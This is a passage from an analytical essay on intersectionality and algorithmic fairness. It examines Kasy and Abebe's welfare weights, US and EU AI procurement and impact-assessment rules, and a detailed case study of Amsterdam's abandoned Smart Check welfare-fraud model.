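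Language models can now read posts in bulk, which largely removes the technical obstacle. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent supporters of Hamas, whose visas it could then cancel. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) reports that foreign journalists and some professionals must now make their profiles public, as H-1B workers and international students already had to. The department says the purpose is to ensure that applicants are eligible under US law, according to Reuters' *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026). The 2026 changes expand whose profiles officers may read, but they don't show that software reads those profiles or decides who gets a visa.

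For the student programme, an auditor could test whether the software misreads Arabic posts more often than English ones. The institutional level adds questions about who decided which opinions can lead to someone losing a visa, whether attending a protest counts as support, and how a student can appeal. Making the software equally accurate in every language would not answer these questions.

### Fair decisions, unequal results

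*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), by the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, makes part of this argument mathematically. It examines fairness measures based on "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. It concentrates on predictive parity, which requires the people a system selects to have the same average merit in every group. An employer that can predict productivity perfectly and hires purely for profit satisfies this condition automatically, so the employer's own goal becomes the standard of fairness.

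Kasy and Abebe object that such fairness measures allow any inequality that merit seems to justify, and leave out inequality outside the algorithm and within groups. A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a decision can be fair by these measures without making outcomes more equal.

Suppose four people apply for jobs that pay $1,000 a month. Two belong to a poor group. The other two belong to a richer group and each get another $1,000 a month from elsewhere. Each group has one productive applicant and one unproductive one. The government subsidises hiring from the poor group, so the employer hires both of its applicants, along with the productive applicant from the richer group. The four incomes are $1,000, $1,000, $1,000 and $2,000. Predictive parity fails because only half of those hired from the poor group are productive.

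The government then ends the subsidy, and the employer hires only the two productive applicants. Predictive parity now holds, but the unproductive applicant from the poor group has no income, while the one from the richer group still has $1,000.

Kasy and Abebe also tried this on data from Compas, a program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by the same amount. The other predicted perfectly who would reoffend within two years. In the table, "high score" means above 4, and the last column gives the width of the range covering the middle half of defendants.

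| Scores | Reoffended, among those with a high score (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Racial gap in days | Spread in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next, as the two percentages converge. Kasy and Abebe conclude that inequality grows at each step, both between and within racial groups. In their figures, the spread does grow at each step, but the racial gap nearly doubles at the first step and then shrinks by half a day. The jail times are estimates that depend on a strong assumption that differences in score were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features.

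### Whose gains does an algorithm count?

Kasy and Abebe then ask who gets to choose an algorithm's goal. They propose measuring power by working backwards from its decisions. Suppose an institution wanted to do as much good as possible after costs, but valued a dollar more for some people than for others. Which values would make its actual decisions the right ones? They call these values implied welfare weights. If ω (omega) is the weight on a person's gains, the rule is:

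selected: ω > cost / gain

not selected: ω < cost / gain

A hypothetical job-training scheme has two applicants, Ana and Ben. A place costs $4,000. It would raise Ana's income by $10,000 on average, even allowing for the chance that she drops out, and Ben's by $5,000. The funder pays the scheme for each graduate, so the scheme uses an algorithm that ranks applicants by how likely they are to finish. Ben has fewer family duties, so he ranks higher, and the scheme accepts only him.

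Ben's weight must be above 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.8, and Ana's must be below 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4. The scheme therefore treats a dollar for Ben as worth more than twice as much as a dollar for Ana. If it had accepted only Ana, equal weights of 0.5 would have explained the decision. An auditor who defined merit as finishing the course might find nothing wrong with the algorithm, since Ben is more likely to finish.

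We can't infer anyone's intentions from the weights. The scheme's staff may like Ana and have no idea that their algorithm undervalues her gains. In this example the cause is the funder's payment rule, and paying for higher incomes instead of graduates might reverse the result. The calculation is a useful addition to the institutional level because it can turn a general complaint about power into a specific question for the funder.

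The formula is also hard to apply, because the auditor has to estimate how much each person would gain, which is difficult for training and harder still for visas. The weights measure how much each person's gains count, not who made the rule. Ana's weight would be just as low if she had designed the scheme herself. Collins's theory is about who holds authority as well as who benefits, so the formula captures only part of the theory.

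Even an audit of inequality depends on the auditor's choices. Kasy and Abebe's guide tells auditors to decide first which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality, and whose outcomes to include. For a visa system, an auditor who counted only US residents could reach the opposite conclusion from one who also counted the applicants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that the debate over whether algorithms can be fair is misguided. He argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so researchers have to study the organisations and politics around the algorithms.

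### Washington's rules on intersectionality

Institutions also affect whether anyone can do this kind of analysis. For some years, official support for it came mainly as advice. *Intersectionality in Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane, 2024) examined four prominent policy reports on the subject. The reports describe a vicious circle in which mostly white, male teams build their own biases into products such as voice assistants and hiring tools. They also argue that earlier diversity programmes failed, and that companies need to change their culture and who holds power, as well as the diversity of their staff. Ulnicane warned that policymakers might treat the reports as a matter for women and minorities and leave the main AI agenda unchanged.

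A year later, the US government opposed intersectionality in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's statement of purpose lists intersectionality among the concepts whose incorporation into AI counts as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). The neutrality principle gives DEI as an example of dogma but doesn't mention intersectionality.

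The order's stated reason is that DEI puts preferred outcomes ahead of truth. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. That was a real defect, and Collins's theory doesn't require anyone to defend it. But none of the order's examples involves a subgroup audit like *Gender Shades*, which made products more accurate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sees a different motive, arguing that the order pressures companies to make their models conform to the administration's own ideology.

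The order remains in force, but the later instructions for applying it use softer wording. The Office of Management and Budget issued them to agencies in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Their version of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI". Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them. Sellers must provide basic documents and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may request the results of bias tests, so the policy doesn't ban measuring bias.

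By October 2026 two large buyers had adopted different language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Its contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The Pentagon stayed closer to the original. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo of 20 October that compliance is mandatory and gave them sample contract language.

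A company could meet all these rules and still compare error rates for Black women and white men. A federal model could also explain Crenshaw's argument to a user who asked about it. The greater risk is that companies become overcautious. The executive order makes a seller pay the cost of removing a model if an agency cancels the contract for noncompliance, although the General Services Administration caps this at 25% of the purchase order. A manager who isn't sure what counts as ideological may find it safer to cancel a project with "intersectional" in its title. This is a prediction from the incentives, and confirming it would take evidence from inside companies.

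### Europe's assessment before use

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These organisations must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Act's stated aim is to protect fundamental rights by identifying these risks in advance.

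The EU AI Act classes visa and asylum screening as high-risk, so Article 27 would require a European agency that wanted ICE's software to identify the people the software might harm before using it. New York's hiring law requires selection rates but little information about the setting in which a tool is used. However, it covers private employers, which mostly fall outside Article 27.

The European assessment is the closest official counterpart to an institutional analysis, but it is limited. The agency assesses its own plan and reports the results to a regulator, but Article 27 doesn't require it to publish them or give up the system. The Act encourages but doesn't require consultation with affected groups. The assessment also doesn't cover the funders and investors on Costanza-Chock's list.

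The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as visa screening, until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The two policies may also apply to the same contract, since the American instructions let agencies ask a seller about any changes it has made to a model to comply with another government's regulations, which could include the AI Act.

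### Institutions outside the United States

Nearly every institution Costanza-Chock names is American. ISO and W3C are international standards bodies, and the list includes no mine, outsourcing firm or foreign government. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) starts from the kinds of institution missing from this list. The "colonial matrix of power" in its title comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, not from Collins. Quijano argued that colonial patterns of control over the economy, authority, gender and knowledge survived the end of colonial rule.

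Muldoon and Wu trace AI's supply chain. Africa produces about 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and people near the mines often bear the pollution while receiving little of the value. Well-paid software jobs are concentrated in rich Western countries, while much of the data labelling goes to poorer ones. In their best-documented case, OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose Kenyan workers read descriptions of murder, torture and child abuse so that ChatGPT could filter such material. They worked nine-hour shifts, and some reported lasting psychological harm. They took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. The comparison is rough, because take-home pay is after tax and the minimum wage may not be. But both figures are Kenyan, so the country's generally low wages can't explain why such distressing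 work paid no better than receptionist work.

An audit of ChatGPT would miss these workers. Their labels might well have reduced abusive output for every group of users, and an auditor would have correctly recorded an improvement.

Muldoon and Wu make a similar argument about knowledge. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that researchers around the world used to train and test image software, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Muldoon and Wu treat this as part of a longer history in which Europeans presented their own ways of classifying the world as universal. The figures don't show that colonialism caused this imbalance, because early internet access and the location of the researchers could produce much the same pattern. Muldoon and Wu also warn against dividing the world into Western oppressors and everyone else. They point out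 that China suffered exploitation by European powers and has since pursued its own expansion.

They also describe resistance that an American list would leave out. Mexico stopped private companies from mining its lithium, and Māori groups have developed ways to protect the ownership and use of their data.

If Collins is right that each society has its own matrix, an analyst who added Kenya to Costanza-Chock's table would also have to consider ethnicity, Kenyan labour law and the country's dependence on foreign employers. Quijano's theory instead describes a single worldwide system. An analyst can combine the two theories by studying each country separately and then examining the contracts that connect them. For ChatGPT's filter, that means asking what OpenAI agreed to pay Sama, what Kenyan law required of Sama as an employer, and which company was responsible for the workers' medical care.

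## What do the three levels show about one real system?

Airport scanners, Facebook's moderation rules and ICE's visa plan each suit one of Collins's levels well. A harder test is to apply all three levels to one system whose builders had already worked hard on fairness, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check. This model scored welfare applications and selected those that staff should investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November.

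Officials knew what could go wrong because Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. When journalists asked Amsterdam for its code, the city supplied it at once, and later ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistical results, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the people involved.

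Neither the journalists nor the city mention Collins, so the use of her levels below is an original interpretation of their evidence.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over this first decision. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from different characteristics so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

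The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice in those investigations could pass into the scores. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

The city had good reasons to try the model. More than half of its investigations of welfare applications found no evidence of wrongdoing, and it hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the real errors. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection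 and save €2.4 million a year.

### What the fairness analysis established

In 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four ways to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under that version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
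| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but by the second measure it was more often wrong about the Dutch applicants it flagged. The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

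That choice has a drawback, because the third measure divides wrong flags by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, but only 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had met its goal exactly by cutting the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position.

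The first version was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. The team counts each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so both groups come to 50. It counts each of the remaining Western applicants as less than one case and each of the remaining non-Western applicants as more than one. The model then learns from data in which nationality has no overall connection with the label.

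In tests, this almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city hadn't checked for this. An imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness when groups differ, but a more accurate one can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it says that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed.

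The live pilot, in the spring and summer of 2023, covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also led to more investigations but was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed one. A higher threshold might have fixed the number of flags, but it would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

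The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel, and without such a review any comparison between the model and caseworkers is weak.

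"Inconclusive" was a reasonable description of the bias results. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the rate for women would have been about 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, even if the model treated the sexes identically.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted to test it for about another year. The city council backed his decision the following April.

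The audit compared groups by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, one attribute at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that reweighting by nationality could leave a model that still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The published figures can't show whether the model discriminated in this way.

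### What a flag means for an applicant

The fairness analysis counts each wrong flag once, whatever happens to the applicant next. Analysis at the personal level focuses mainly on those consequences. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. Meanwhile, a payment someone needs for rent may arrive late.

Many recipients know the history of these powers. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, learned that a neighbour who worked at the local welfare office had been secretly recording a male friend's visits. The office cut off her benefits on the theory that he might be supporting the family. She challenged the decision in court and won, but investigators are still nicknamed "toothbrush counters".

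The city chose its fairness measure because it knew that needless investigations do harm, and Harry Bodaar, one of its welfare policy advisers, told reporters that the city had "wrongly harassed people". But the measure captured that harm poorly. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a national list of government algorithms, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. A second employee then investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. Some wrong flags may therefore have been caught at the first check and delayed the applicant only briefly.

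The measure could also miss people who suffered more. Lighthouse Reports defines a flag as correct if the application warranted investigation. An honest applicant with confusing paperwork could therefore be correctly flagged, go through the whole investigation and be cleared, without being counted as a wrong flag.

The city could have recorded how many days each payment was late and how many people received a summons or a home visit, and then compared those figures across groups. It could also have followed cases as far as the penalty. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the board of UWV, a national benefits agency, has had an internal analysis since December 2025 which found that its fraud unit fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. UWV is a different agency, but a city with perfectly equal flags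 could have the same problem with its penalties.

The evidence at this level is thin. The *MIT Technology Review* account quotes recipients and their advocates, but no applicant flagged by Smart Check. The experience of flagged applicants is therefore inferred from the investigators' powers and from older cases.

### What the Participation Council objected to

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on work and welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

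Open Research Amsterdam lists three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It thought the city was using a disproportionate amount of personal data, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control.

At a fraud rate of 3%, about 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent, and caseworkers would flag about 70. Even if they caught every fraudulent application, 40 of the 70 flagged applicants would not have committed fraud. A better model could reduce the number flagged, as the city hoped. The city could answer that honest mistakes lead to debt too, so the 3% figure understates how many applications had problems worth finding. The council argued that neither benefit justified checking everyone by algorithm.

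Officials dropped age and reduced the number of variables, then went ahead with the experiment. These were real changes, and Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the council with "valuable input", but they fully addressed only the first objection. The council had asked the city not to run the experiment, but the city treated its advice as help with the design, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Open Research Amsterdam's *Following up*, part of the city's guidance on participation in AI projects, tells staff that some decisions will go against what citizens say.

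Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may have been right that it would never have agreed, but Collins's idea of community suggests that the emotion could also be read as shared knowledge of how the welfare office treats people. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. When reporters asked her about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always pointed it out. The city's own test later found unequal treatment by caseworkers too.

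This doesn't make the council right about everything, and 15 people can't speak for some 35,000 recipients without disagreement. They also weren't the only ones to suspect the caseworkers. A letter from the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020) shows that the elected city council had already asked by 2020 how officials prevented bias in handling welfare applications.

The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023, weeks after Groot Wassink stopped the project, the city's executive proposed repealing the ordinance that had set up the council, and a decision by Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) repealed it. The decision does not link the repeal to Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of a new advisory council's maximum of twelve seats for clients or their representatives. The new council's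 appointment rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) exclude former members of either council, which brings in new people but also shuts out those who remember the argument over Smart Check.

### Why look for suspicious applications at all?

Amsterdam had to keep checking welfare claims. After the investigation was published, a city spokesperson said that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". The city could decide how to select people for investigation, but it had much less say over what happened to people who had been overpaid.

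*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) traces this system back to reforms that began in the 1970s. Governments tied support more closely to work, gave municipalities more responsibility and urged them to reduce the number of recipients. The chapter examines Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, which used 315 variables, several of them related to motherhood, language courses or past partners. It cites Collins on stereotypes of Black mothers, which makes it the closest scholarly precedent for applying her work to Smart Check. It argues that officials could have found the model's biases before using it by examining its categories and their history.

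The same method would have had mixed success in Amsterdam. The city had already removed the most obvious categories, and the history would have led an analyst to expect bias against migrant mothers. The first version did disadvantage migrants, but it also disadvantaged men. In the pilot, the system was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Migrant mothers may still have fared worst, but nobody published figures for them.

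The institutional level is more useful for asking who approved the project. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked. The project cost roughly €500,000 by the city's estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague wondering whether the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

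De Zwart proposed an algorithm with a different goal, finding people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A kinder goal doesn't remove the institutional problem, though. Since 2022 the national benefits office has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024. But Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws. Staff who look for benefit abuse could read the advisers' notes, so parents who asked for help might have been giving evidence to investigators.

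Dutch institutions still disagree about whether to allow such systems. In October 2023 Amsterdam's executive defended algorithms to the city's auditors and opposed a ban (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk profiling now, ahead of a legal ban (van Trigt, 2026). Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants in Amsterdam again. Caseworkers now do this work again, although the city's analysis found their decisions biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

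### Which findings needed the framework?

The table lists the main findings and who reached them.

| Finding | Who reached it | Did it need the three levels? |
|---|---|---|
| The first version disadvantaged non-Western nationals | City data scientists | No |
| Reweighting widened the gap for parents | Lighthouse Reports | No |
| Equal treatment by nationality could hide bias against migrant women | De Zwart | No, but it needed intersectionality |
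| Checking everyone was disproportionate | Participation Council | No |
| Elected politicians heard too late | IJmker | No |
| The money might have done more good elsewhere | IJmker, de Zwart and recipients' advocates | No |
| The count of wrong flags measured the burden poorly | Follows from tracing one application through the office | It helped, but a careful statistician could have found it |

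Fairness researchers can also reach institutional conclusions on their own. Hilde Weerts, an algorithmic fairness researcher, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

The levels are more useful for matching objections to answers. The Participation Council objected at the institutional level that the city should not run the experiment, and officials responded by removing variables. De Zwart questioned the legitimacy of predicting people's behaviour, and the city offered bias tests in reply. A team that recorded each objection by level would have noticed that nobody with authority had answered the largest ones. A good project manager might have noticed this without the levels, but in Amsterdam the mismatch lasted until the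 pilot failed.

It is uncertain whether this analysis would have changed a decision earlier. At the personal level, the city might have chosen a better measure of harm, but it probably would still have run the pilot. At the community level, the city already had clear advice to stop 20 months before it did. The council had no power to make officials follow that advice, and no analysis would have given it that power.

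The best chance to intervene was at the institutional level. If officials had taken the project to the city council in 2021, before the city had spent most of the money, its members could have debated whether to profile applicants and what evidence would prove the model fair. On the question of evidence, ordinary statistics would have helped more than Collins's framework. With the error rates in the earlier example, an 80% chance of detecting a 22% gap between men and women would have required about 6,000 applications, nearly four times as many as the city had in the pilot.

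Stopping earlier would also have had a drawback. If the city had ended the project when the Participation Council told it to, it would not have measured its caseworkers' bias, which it did later as part of testing Smart Check.

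## What happened when researchers tried to work this way?

Nobody in Amsterdam set out to apply Collins's theory, so Smart Check can't show what happens when a team tries. Other researchers said from the start that they were working with intersectionality, but two reviews of their papers found little of the theory in the technical work. A few projects used more of it, including one that helps activists record killings of women and another that looks for biased language in an archive's catalogue.

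### Thirty papers and six tenets

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness. They took six tenets from a book on intersectionality by Collins and the sociologist Sirma Bilge, and wrote three or four questions about each. A paper counted as engaging with a tenet if it answered at least one of the questions, even implicitly.

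| Tenet | One of the questions | Papers that answered at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combinations of social categories? | 97% |
| Social inequality | Do they ground their work in the social or historical context of inequality? | 83% |
| Social justice | Do they give social justice as their motivation? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss relationships between social groups or structures? | 60% |
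| Social context | Do they state their own social context or position? | 57% |
| Social power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

These percentages are generous because the criteria are easy to meet. Almost any paper that turns up in a search for intersectionality considers combinations such as race and gender, which is enough to meet the criterion for complexity. A paper meets the criterion for power just by mentioning it. According to Ovalle and colleagues, *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, which introduced the ε measure, refers to systems of power in its abstract and never discusses them again. This criticism is a little harsh, because the paper considers how racism and poverty affect people's qualifications. Ovalle and colleagues also say that the paper cites no relevant literature, but their own table records that it does.

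When the researchers counted only papers that answered three or more questions on a tenet, the share counted for relationality fell from 60% (18 papers) to 7% (2 papers). Relationality has only three questions, so those two papers had answered all of them. One question is whether the authors comment on how their own identities shape their research. Computer scientists don't usually include such a statement in a technical paper, so part of the drop is probably due to writing conventions.

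The main finding is that AI researchers overwhelmingly reduce intersectionality to subgroup fairness. In one of the papers, a team combined two columns, ethnicity and marital status, into a single variable called "EthnicMarital" and presented this as its treatment of intersectional fairness. A lender could use such a variable to discover that its model rejects divorced women from one ethnic group too often, and could then adjust the scores. The variable would not show why those women had shorter credit histories, which is where an analysis of power would begin. Vethman (2025) also notes the criticism that subgroup fairness is a narrow and mainly technical reading of intersectionality.

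Even researchers who discussed power tended to place it inside the AI system, as if a model could harm people without anyone having designed it or decided to use it. Ovalle and colleagues name Kasy and Abebe as an exception, because Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose an algorithm's goal. Several other papers based their definitions of fairness on discrimination law, including the four-fifths rule. Ovalle and colleagues point out that such papers often cite Crenshaw, who argued that discrimination law had failed Black women.

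Costanza-Chock had held up *Gender Shades* as the example for others to follow, but Ovalle and colleagues classify it as a study of intersecting subgroups and criticise researchers who cite it as a source on intersectionality. They would keep subgroup tests, but they want researchers to state the social assumptions behind their statistics and to work with the communities that AI systems harm.

### How far to trust the review

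Ovalle and colleagues found the 30 papers through one Google Scholar search for "intersectionality machine learning". It returned 75 relevant papers, and they kept those from AI venues. The search reasonably approximates what a newcomer to the subject would find, but it would miss papers that studied race, class and power together under other names.

Three people rated 11 of the papers and agreed 83% of the time on average, though only 67% on some papers. The other 19 may have had only one rater each. If a second rater had changed the verdict on power for three of those papers, the 53% figure could have been as low as 43% or as high as 63%, still far below the figure for complexity. Ovalle and colleagues also disclose that the raters are all trans people of color, and that this probably made them more alert to certain passages, such as one about airport security.

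The comparisons between types of paper are much weaker. Of the 22 papers that cite scholarship on intersectionality, 64% engage with power, compared with 25% of the 8 that don't. (A later passage gives 53% for the first figure, but that is the share of all 30 papers.) If citing this scholarship made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 7% of the time. Even a statistically reliable gap wouldn't show that reading Collins leads engineers to think about power, since people who already care about power are more likely to read her.

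Some categories contain only four or five papers. None of the five on preparing data engaged with power, relationality or social context, but one exception would have raised the share from zero to 20%. Ovalle and colleagues also report that 71% of papers covering the whole development process engaged with social context, but they list only five papers in that category, which cannot produce that percentage. Their statement that no engineering papers engaged with power seems to rest on one paper, because they also put the other 10 engineering papers in other categories.

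A published paper is also an incomplete record of a project. A team may have spent months with an affected community and then cut its description of that work to meet a page limit. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge this, and they blame publishing incentives more than individual researchers. Their review did not examine whether teams that engaged with more tenets built better systems.

### Two verdicts on the same work

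Turcios, Smith and Boyd (2025), in *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines*, looked at fewer projects in more detail. From 23 papers, they chose three that explicitly cited Crenshaw and judged them against five guidelines. A project should treat identities as shaping one another, take account of inequality when collecting data, attend to history and culture, avoid simplifying people to suit the mathematics, and be ethical and transparent. The guidelines break down into 17 criteria, making 51 judgments across the three projects.

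| Project | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions from US census data | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Design workshops | 1 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Study of writing from the nineteenth-century US South | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Because some groups in the census project, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), were too small, its researchers tried to improve predictions for Black women by also learning from data on white women and Black men. Turcios and colleagues object that this contradicts the idea that race and gender shape each other, because it assumes that a model can learn about Black women from groups that share only their race or their gender. The General Motors case illustrates their concern.

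An engineer could fairly answer that the assumption can be tested. If borrowing data makes predictions for Black women more accurate, refusing to borrow it leaves them with a worse model. Turcios and colleagues have a stronger case against another step in the project, which reassigned people in the "Other" racial category to whichever named group their data most resembled. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle whether that was acceptable, because those people had not chosen the groups.

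Two years earlier, Ovalle and colleagues had recommended this same census paper as an example of statistics that preserve the distinct social and historical characteristics of intersecting groups. They also recommended the design workshops for how the organisers reflected on their own assumptions, while Turcios and colleagues found that the organisers had failed to examine their own privilege. Both teams know the theory well and draw on Collins and Crenshaw, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same work.

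This disagreement matters more than the low scores because a team that wanted to know whether it had applied the theory properly would get different answers depending on whom it asked. Turcios and colleagues don't report whether separate raters agreed on their 51 judgments, but they call the guidelines preliminary and plan to test them on more projects.

Some of their criticisms may also set a standard that no project could meet. The study of the US South used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. It found that the texts gave Black men more authority than white women. Turcios and colleagues reasonably question whether this pattern reflected who held power. But they also fault the researcher for not asking the writers, who were long dead, what they had meant.

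### Workshops without a model

Goda Klumbyte, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor described their design workshops in *Critical Tools for Machine Learning* (2022). The workshops gave participants four concepts from feminist and other critical theory to use in designing machine learning systems. They fully met one criterion, acknowledging the wider effects of their work on society. No project fully met any other criterion.

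"Situated knowledges" means that people always know the world from some position in it, which is close to Collins's idea of a standpoint. "Figuration" examines the people designers imagine they are building for, such as "the user". "Diffraction" means reading different ideas through one another to learn from their differences. "Critical fabulation" uses storytelling to imagine the lives of people missing from the records.

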